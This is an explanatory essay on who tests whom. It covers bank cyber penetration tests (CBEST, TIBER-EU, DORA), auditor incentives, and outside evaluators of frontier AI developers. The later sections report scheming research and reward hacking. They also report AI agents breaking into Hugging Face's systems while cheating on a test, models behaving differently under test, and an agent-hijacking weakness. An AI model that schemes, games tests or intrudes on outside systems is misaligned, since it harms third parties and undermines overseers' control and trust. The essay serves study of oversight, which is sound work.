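The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

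- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

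The remaining factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of soot and dust readings were over the legal limit. In independent measurements, 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit companies that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Their qualifications were the same under both, so better incentives must explain the difference.

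Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which makes sense because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

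Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people rechecking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory.

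### What bank supervisors can learn from it

The experiment is strong evidence that certification and formal rules may not keep auditors honest when the client chooses them, pays them and wants a particular answer. It isn't evidence that bank tests are as unreliable as those audits. Gujarat's regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them, whereas a bank supervisor follows the test for months and questions the testers. CBEST also has no pass mark, so a bank can't pay a tester to report a pass.

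A bank like Fernhill loses money when criminals rob it, so it has more use for an honest report than a factory owner who loses no money when his chimney pollutes the town.

A pollution reading is also much easier to check than a penetration test. An engineer can return ten days later and measure the same chimney, but a second team of testers would have to search for months, against defenders who had heard about the first attack. Even if the second team found a new route, that wouldn't show whether the first team had been lazy or unlucky.

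Supervisors could use a cheaper check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. At Fernhill, the supervisor and one member of the control team could plant a harmless dummy account with a weak password near the testers' likely route. If the testers missed it, the test manager would have a reason to examine the rest of their work. The check would fail if the bank warned the testers, and it would catch carelessness better than deliberate leniency.

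The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings matched an independent measurement, whether the readings were high or low. Testers have no such measurement to match. If a supervisor paid them for each flag, they would have a reason to exaggerate and to take risks with live systems.

### Reviewers whom the regulator can appoint

As far as the researchers knew in 2013, audited parties hired their own auditors in every market. British financial regulators could already make an exception. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require an independent review of a firm by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The Financial Services Act 2012 added a power for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to contract with the expert directly.

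In reviews for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator always sets the scope and the firm always pays, whichever of them appoints the reviewer. A regulator can therefore control who does the review without paying for it.

| | FCA, 2025/26 | PRA, 2025/26 | PRA, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews commissioned | 31 | 14 | 28 |
| Regulator appointed the reviewer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Firm appointed the reviewer | 26 | 14 | 23 |
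| Total cost | £47.6 million for the 19 reviews completed that year | £7.0 million, partly estimated | £22.2 million |
| Average cost | £2.5 million | £0.5 million | £0.8 million |

The two regulators' costs aren't directly comparable because the FCA counts reviews that finished during the year and the PRA counts those it commissioned. The PRA says cheaper reviews of firms' regulatory reporting contributed to the fall in its costs.

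Together, the regulators left the appointment to the firm in 40 of 45 cases in 2025/26. The PRA's *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27* lists four reviews for March to May 2026, one of them under a direct contract. The regulators may prefer to avoid the work of hiring and managing a contractor. The power to contract directly could still deter firms from proposing weak reviewers, since they know the regulator can choose another.

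It is hard to tell whether direct appointment costs more. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) gives £257,940 for one review under an FCA contract and an average of about £183,000 for two that the firms arranged. Three reviews are too few to show a pattern, and the FCA normally includes VAT only in the cost of reviews it arranges itself.

These reviews mostly concern matters such as financial crime and risk controls. Only three of the 45 were classified as technology and information management, and the figures don't show whether any of those involved an attack on live systems.

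Supervisors could use the same arrangement for threat-led tests, but Fernhill would then have to let people it hadn't chosen attack its payment system. If they crashed it, Fernhill could blame the supervisor. The testers might also exaggerate their findings to please the supervisor, and they could still hope to sell Fernhill other services afterwards.

As a compromise, Fernhill could name three accredited companies it trusts, and the supervisor could pick one at random, at a fee fixed in advance. A company would still want to get on the list, but pleasing Fernhill would only give it a one-in-three chance of the work, and it couldn't win by offering a cheaper, less thorough test. But three suitable companies would have to be free at the same time, which may be difficult while experienced testers are scarce.

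## What the tests have found, and how quickly the findings age

Supervisors keep the reports on individual firms secret, but the British regulators publish a yearly review that describes the weaknesses CBEST testers exploited, without naming any firm.

### Thirteen tests in 2025

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure such as clearing houses. The testers most often imitated states, organised criminals or malicious employees. They usually got in through a supplier, a deceived member of staff or an insider's access.

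The regulators sort the weaknesses into five areas:

- Security settings varied between machines, some systems lacked updates, and some firms hadn't encrypted their stored data well enough.
- Firms allowed weak passwords, stored passwords in readable form or gave administrator accounts more access than they needed.
- Badly tuned monitoring tools missed the early stages of an attack or the removal of data.
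- Networks lacked internal barriers, for example between the systems where programmers try out software and the live ones.
- Employees fell for deceptive messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks didn't properly check who was calling.

Using a password found in a spreadsheet doesn't take the skills of a state intelligence service, and real criminals exploit the same faults. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed a commentary to the review, cites Scattered Spider, a criminal group that has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords.

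The regulators also describe a typical attack. The testers collect employees' names and roles from public sources and send one of them a convincing email. Once inside, they hide malicious code within a trusted program so that it survives a restart. They search shared drives for passwords, then move from machine to machine with the remote-access tools the firm's administrators use.

### What 469 successes mean

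The regulators count 469 successful tactics in the 2025 tests, about 36 per test. The term comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, where a tactic is the purpose of a step, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. The catalogue lists far fewer than 469 tactics, so the regulators are presumably counting each time testers achieved one.

The figure is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, which the regulators don't give. The firms stopped only 6% of the steps if the testers tried 500, but 91% if they tried 5,000.

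The successes also vary in seriousness. Collecting names from a public website counts as reconnaissance and hardly ever fails. Taking over an administrator's account is much worse for the bank, but the total doesn't show how often that happened. The regulators don't report how many flags the testers captured or how many successes depended on leg-ups, so a reader can't tell how many of the 13 firms had an important business service that the testers could have stopped.

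The number doesn't show a trend either. The Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023), a letter to firms, reported over 350 findings from tests on 14 firms, or about 25 per firm. A finding is presumably a weakness, and testers might use one weakness in several successful steps. The rise from 25 to 36 could come entirely from a change in what the regulators counted.

### The same faults in three reviews

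The Bank of England didn't publish the appendix containing the details behind the 2022 letter. According to the FCA, the 2023 review was the first that the regulators published in full, so only three years can be properly compared. The table draws on the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), its 2024 review for CBEST's tenth anniversary, and the 2025 review.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
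|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure settings | Faulty templates and certificates | Inconsistent settings, missing updates | Inconsistent settings, missing updates |
| Exposed passwords | Left in internal file stores | Weak, or stored in readable form | Weak, or stored in readable form |
| Excessive access | Accounts with more rights than they needed | Too few limits on administrators | Too few limits on administrators and service accounts |
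| No second check at login | Missing on critical systems such as servers | Missing on some administrator logins | Not listed |
| Poorly divided networks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Gaps in monitoring | Too little logging | Badly tuned detection, uninspected traffic | Badly tuned detection, uninspected traffic |
| Careless or deceived staff | Too much detail in job adverts | The same, plus deceptive emails | The same, plus helpdesks |
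| Poorly protected data | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

Six of the eight weaknesses appear every year. The regulators already called weaknesses in corporate networks "a recurring issue" in 2023. A fault marked "Not listed" may still have been present, since the regulators choose which faults to mention.

Some faults in how firms respond to attacks appear only in the earlier reviews. In 2024 the regulators described firms that noticed the testers but couldn't shut them out. Other firms lacked a suitable channel for coordinating their response, so an intruder might have been able to follow the defenders' plans.

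The 2023 review is the only one that lists good practice alongside the gaps. Some firms had passwords that resisted the testers' cracking tools, and some staff promptly reported the testers' fake emails. Firms with securely configured basic systems disrupted the simpler attacks by less skilled simulated attackers. The regulators also wrote that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. They don't say how they measured maturity, and the claim is circular if they judged it partly from how firms did in the tests.

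### Detecting faults or failing to repair them

The published reviews are consistent with both a favourable and a critical view of CBEST. A supporter could say that the tests keep finding these faults because they are good at detecting them, and a critic could reply that the faults should have gone after more than ten years of testing.

The regulators test different firms in different years, so a weak password found in 2025 may belong to a bank that had never been tested before. Even if the same bank appeared twice, a list of faults would hide much of its progress. Suppose Fernhill, the invented bank, has 40,000 accounts and one in a thousand has a weak password, which gives the testers 40 ways in. If Fernhill fixes nine-tenths of them, four remain, and the testers need only one, so the next review would still list weak passwords.

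The tested firms may also be unrepresentative. Regulators pick firms that matter to the financial system, which probably have bigger security budgets than most, so smaller firms may well have weaker security. But regulators can also choose a firm because an incident has worried them, which would make the tested group look worse than its peers. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

The regulators could answer the question better than outsiders can, because they track each firm's repairs. They could report how often a second test finds a fault that the firm said it had fixed. The 2025 review doesn't include this figure, but in it the regulators write that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient" and that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. They also ask firms to check that a fix works in practice and has reduced the risk, which suggests that firms don't yet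 do this reliably.

In the same review, the regulators strongly encourage firms to change testing companies between CBEST tests and say they will look more closely at firms that don't. New testers bring different methods, and a testing company that expects to be replaced gains less from pleasing the bank. But changing companies makes the results of the two tests harder to compare. If the second company finds less, the bank may have improved or the new testers may be weaker.

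### How firms rate their own intelligence work

CBEST also assesses how well firms study the people who might attack them. In the 2025 review, firms scored themselves above their targets in all four areas of this work. They scored highest in threat intelligence operations, which means collecting and analysing information about attackers and delivering it to those who need it.

In 2023 and 2024 that area was one of the two weakest. The regulators don't explain the reversal. Real improvement may explain part of it, but a jump from near the bottom to the top in a year is large, and a different mix of firms could produce the same result. Firms may also have scored themselves more generously, even though the intelligence provider challenges their scores.

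The regulators interpret the 2025 scores as a sign that firms have well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats, but poor detection was one of the five areas of weakness that testers exploited that year. Both can be true, because a bank may know a lot about a gang's methods and still fail to notice the gang on its own network. But good intelligence is much less useful if it doesn't help defenders notice an attack. The scores are also weak evidence because the regulators don't say who set the targets or how demanding they were.

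### What Europe has reported

Britain publishes more about its results than the EU does. It is unclear how many TIBER-EU tests firms have completed, and the best available figure is for tests that authorities have ordered. In March 2026, an official told a seminar run by Eurofi, a European think tank on financial regulation, that around 80 banking groups had received notice of a mandatory test. Eurofi's summary, *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), doesn't name its speakers. The groups are probably the larger banks that the ECB supervises, since the official went on to discuss the ECB's guidance.

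Testing eighty groups every three years would mean about 27 tests a year, not counting insurers or payment companies, which is twice the number in the 2025 CBEST review. If European authorities pooled the anonymised results, they would soon have much more evidence than Britain has.

Danish firms have taken part in voluntary TIBER tests since 2019. Another official at the seminar said that these had improved cyber resilience across the sector at technical, organisational and strategic levels, and had helped the senior managers of tested firms understand better what was at stake. This is useful testimony from somebody close to the programme, but it came without figures, and officials who have promoted a scheme for years are likely to think well of it.

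### Whether tests make attacks rarer or milder

The British reviews don't track whether tested firms later suffer fewer or less damaging attacks. Such a study would be difficult because the tests are mainly meant to prevent rare disasters. One official at the Eurofi seminar said the financial sector hadn't yet experienced a major cyber attack. If neither tested nor untested firms have had a disaster, comparing them can't show whether the tests help prevent one.

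In January 2024 the ECB (2024) launched a stress test that required banks to show how they would respond to and recover from a fictitious attack. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and the attack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. A threat-led test mostly examines the stages before response and recovery.

Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports a study of the 109 banks after the test. Average spending on cyber security rose by 45%, and by 81% among banks that had spent too little for their level of risk. The number of critical systems that had reached the end of their supported life fell by 41%. Incidents became slightly less frequent, and their financial cost fell significantly.

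The ECB achieved this without imposing extra capital requirements or publishing any bank's results. Spending rose mainly at banks that had on-site inspections or received detailed findings from supervisors, and did not change significantly at banks under little scrutiny.

The article doesn't name the study, and it dates the start of the exercise to April 2026, more than two years after it began. Supervisors also don't inspect banks at random. They probably look hardest at weak ones, which have the most room to raise their spending and might have done so anyway.

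If the result is right, it suggests that some of the benefit of a threat-led test may come from the supervisor's attention. A bank that has to report on its repairs every month may spend more on security whatever the testers found. The simulated attack would still show the bank where to spend the money.

DORA may eventually allow a direct study, because it requires firms both to report major incidents and to undergo tests. Firms reported over 3,000 such incidents in 2025, 60% of which affected the credit sector, according to Global Relay's *ICT risk increasingly borderless*. Researchers could compare incidents at banks that took their first mandatory test early with incidents at similar banks still waiting for theirs.

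Researchers would have to leave out incidents that no tester could have prevented. At the Eurofi seminar an official said that 38% of the major incidents banks reported came from changes to their own IT, such as a faulty update. Researchers would also have to account for the fact that a bank with better monitoring notices and reports more attacks, so a good test could make its record look worse for a year or two.

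### Why good results expire first

A threat-led test describes a bank as it was over a few months. Suppose testers attack a bank called Fernhill from January to March 2026. Under DORA, the reports and the joint replay take up the summer, the bank finishes its repairs in 2027, and the next attack may not begin until 2029. By then Fernhill will have installed new software, hired new staff and signed contracts with suppliers the testers never examined.

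Findings that a bank is vulnerable stay accurate longer than findings that it withstood an attack. Fernhill's testers found an old administrator account that nobody had closed, and that finding stays true until somebody closes the account, however attackers change. They also spent a month failing to reach the payment hub from the office network. That result depends on the testers' skill, tools and time, so it can go out of date without any change at Fernhill, since an attacker with better tools may reach the hub in a week.

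If a bank's security chief cites a month of failed test attacks as evidence that the hub is safe, the board should ask, after a year or two, whether better-equipped attackers would fail too. The recurring faults in the CBEST reviews stay relevant longer, because fixing weak passwords and network barriers hinders nearly every kind of attacker.

The scenarios also go out of date. Intelligence providers build them from past attacks, which is sensible when attackers improve gradually, but a scenario based on last year's attacks may underestimate next year's if attackers' tools are improving quickly.

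### What changed in 2026

British authorities concluded in 2026 that attackers' tools had improved quickly. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury jointly warned that the cyber capabilities of frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at much higher speed, greater scale and lower cost (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026).

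If the authorities are right, even skilled certified testers imitate a weaker attacker than a bank might face if they work without such models. Testers can close part of that gap in new tests by using the models, but that doesn't update results from 2024 or 2025.

In *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, a speech she gave as a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, Oakes cited the AI models Mythos, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, as examples. She called them a step change that could make attacks much cheaper and shorten the time between someone discovering a weakness and someone exploiting it. She warned that a firm judged resilient today might not be tomorrow, and told businesses to plan for more frequent testing.

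Oakes mentioned that the National Cyber Security Centre had reported over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. The threat was already growing before either model was released, so neither model can have caused this rise.

An industry speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that attacks that once took weeks to prepare now took days. The speaker was also describing their own company's AI defences and so had a commercial interest in the claim, but it matches the authorities' view.

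Shorter attacks change what a bank needs to learn from a test. At Fernhill an analyst noticed a suspicious login in the second week, and the testers had time to lie low for eight days. A bank that takes two days to investigate an alarm might cope with patient human intruders, but it would be too late to stop software that gets from the first login to the payment system in an afternoon.

In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the MP who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Governor wrote that firms should plan for more vulnerabilities and faster patching as a lasting condition, and that this could itself cause disruption if testing and recovery can't keep up. Changes to IT already account for 38% of banks' major incidents in the EU. A bank that rushes out a badly tested update can interrupt its own payments even when no one is attacking it.

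### How supervisors responded

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported that the Bank of England was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS in which several firms are disrupted at once and have less time to respond. Current CBEST tests examine one firm at a time, so they can't show whether ten banks would compete for the same few incident-response companies in the same week.

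In its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England said that AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to the growing sophistication of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't cut off a criminal's access to a model he has downloaded, as it could if he were using its online service.

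Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) sets out the measures:

- The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test.
- It is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.
- In December 2026 the authorities will rehearse how they would coordinate their response to several AI-related incidents at once.
- A forum launched in July brings together the regulators, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms that have access to advanced models.
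- The Bank, the PRA and the FCA are consulting until 26 February 2027 on draft guidance about managing cyber risk.

The draft guidance explains how existing requirements on governance, operational risk, resilience and suppliers apply to cyber security, and adds no new rules. This approach makes sense if the main problem is that firms neglect the basics, as the CBEST reviews suggest. It does less for a firm that already follows the rules but whose test results go out of date. Few firms seem to need persuading that frontier AI matters to their risks. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected its cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

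The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explains that the Bank invites systemically important firms to take part voluntarily, in rotation, to explore the effects of a severe disruption across the financial system. The stress test can therefore examine recovery and knock-on effects between firms. Unlike CBEST, it doesn't involve breaking into firms' systems, so it can't discover that a particular bank has left an administrator account open.

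The findings are also slow to appear. The Bank launched the 2026 edition, which covers the failure of a cloud provider, in April and expects to publish the results in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the findings on frontier AI would appear in 2028. The people writing that scenario will have to guess how attackers will work by then, or accept that the lessons will describe the previous year's threat.

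None of the measures that Business Quarter describes shortens the interval between threat-led tests. Supervisors could already order more frequent tests without new legislation. The small number of experienced testers and the length of each test are more likely than the law to limit how often tests can be run.

A cheaper option would be to repeat only the parts of a test that have aged. After a year, Fernhill's supervisor could send testers back to spend two weeks on the payment hub alone, with current AI tools and the original leg-up. They would need no new intelligence report, and if they failed again, the supervisor would learn much more about the hub than it could from the year-old failure. The method would suit only places where the first testers got stuck, and the defenders might be unusually alert so soon after a test.

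Andrew Bailey, the Governor, also wants countries, especially China, to cooperate more on testing new AI models before and after release, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. CBEST can show how a bank copes with an attacker who already has such a model. Testing the model before release could show what an attacker would be able to do with it, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold it back.

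## Who tests AI developers now

A financial supervisor can order a bank to undergo a threat-led test, but developers of frontier AI models mostly decide for themselves which outside organisations, if any, test their models or safeguards. These organisations are called third-party evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes their work. Some measure what a model can do, such as hacking or helping to build a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, or assess a company's safety procedures.

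In any testing arrangement, outsiders' control depends partly on who decides that a test happens, who picks the tester, who pays, and who sees the report. In CBEST, the supervisor decides, the bank picks and pays accredited companies, and the supervisor receives the reports with the sensitive details removed.

### Testing by invitation

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are two of the best-known evaluators. Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The developer usually gives evaluators access to a new model before its release. Some of their results then appear in the system card, the developer's document on the model's abilities and risks.

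In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and British and American government institutes among its outside testers. It gave testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI said that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides what is relevant. But testers use their own techniques to judge a particular ability, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

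In a December 2024 study listed in its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research found that several of six leading models were capable of scheming when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The study did not show how often the models would scheme in ordinary use.

Evaluators differ in how they are funded. METR receives money from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and from the UK's AI Security Institute. It accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models, but refuses funding from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. A developer therefore can't reward METR with a fee, as a bank can reward its testers, but it can stop inviting METR to test its models. NPR calls the power dynamic between evaluators and companies "lopsided".

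METR obtained broader access in early 2026 for a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the most capable models they were using internally and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. METR gave each company a private report, then published a joint report after each company had approved what it could disclose. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the joint report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The regulators' published CBEST reviews contain no comparable assurance.

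In a separate exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and METR reports finding several new vulnerabilities. This is the closest equivalent to a CBEST test because it targeted a working company's defences, but it was much smaller. The smallest team and shortest attack that DORA allows add up to 36 person-weeks if everyone works full time, compared with METR's three.

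Evaluators also complain that their tests come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. A dangerous model could already have done harm inside the company by then. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which an evaluator can't learn from the model alone. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

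Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants wider access, but one incident supports the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was running these agents internally, so a check on a finished product couldn't have caught them.

Afterwards OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

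### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, so they can watch how it trains and uses its models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun its work. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

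Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. The Bank of England's guide describes weaker protection for CBEST testers, who have no right to publish anything. But CBEST findings reach a regulator, and METR's arrangement has no equivalent.

The terms came out of a negotiation. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Because developers chose these terms, they can presumably choose narrower ones next time.

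Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

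The consultancy Accenture also evaluates AI developers through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. A testing company that hopes to sell a bank more services has the same conflict of interest, but DORA at least bars some kinds of conflicting work during a test.

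According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR's researchers are there daily and talk with staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as they would with colleagues. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, and they work for a regulator that can order it to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic or the public responds.

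### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. The principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
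- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is still at the planning stage.
- Transluce, another nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success.
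- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may improve OpenAI's models, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

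Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest answers to the four questions. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

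Two of the terms make up for some of this. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The complete, unredacted findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like a bank supervisor, the committee can therefore learn of findings that OpenAI keeps out of the public report, but it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation and is not a public authority.

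Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Readers can then discount the conclusions, but they won't know what the employee said.

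Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

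Employees may not speak freely to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but an employee who has read the story may say less to Apollo than a bank's security chief would say to the Bank of England.

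### State testers

Britain and the United States have public bodies whose own staff test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards for industry. Both began as AI safety institutes and were renamed in 2025.

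Government AI institutes reverse the CBEST arrangement, because they have the technical staff but can't compel a developer to give them access. The developer and the institute agree on a test, and public money pays for the institute's work. Both see the results, and the public sees whatever either of them publishes.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known technique for hijacking AI agents, these could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said that the British institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

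These were useful findings about real defences, and the company had a commercial reason to want them. Neither institute could have insisted on testing if OpenAI had declined. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, but this too is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

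### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and have their boards oversee the process. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

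The White House has since set deadlines for the companies, which agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each board should also have met by the January deadline to review compliance (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

A company that complies with the accord will therefore have some outside review, which not every developer had before. The company still picks the auditor and, presumably, pays for the audit. A committee of the company's board reviews compliance, and the published milestones include no report to the government. The accord's wording is also broad enough that the external auditor could probably be either a consultancy paid by the developer or a nonprofit that refuses the developer's money.

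ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has linked its November assessments to the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly meet the accord but fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. If so, a developer can satisfy the accord without letting outsiders see nearly as much as an employee can.

### California and Illinois

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to disclose how much they involved third-party evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any.

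Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers and their models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. The attorney general could have revoked an organisation's designation.

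Under that version the developer decides whether to seek certification and picks a certifier that the state has approved. The state would control who may certify, much as CREST's register controls who may test banks, but it wouldn't choose the scenarios or approve the plans for individual tests. (A related measure, AB 1405, deals with a registry of AI auditors.) Certifiers that depended on developers for their business might compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. The legal defence makes this more worrying, because a lenient certificate could prevent an injured person from getting compensation. A CBEST test gives a bank no such defence.

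Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits every year from 2028, so a developer cannot skip a year because a new model is late or the last audit went badly. DORA works on a similar principle.

Annual audits are more frequent than DORA's tests, but they can be much less demanding. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for monitoring its AI agents, that someone signs the forms and that the records are complete, without trying to get an agent past the monitors. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies normally do, the auditor has the same reasons to please the client as a bank's testers. The prospect of the next fee is a stronger temptation when the work is yearly than when it comes every three years.

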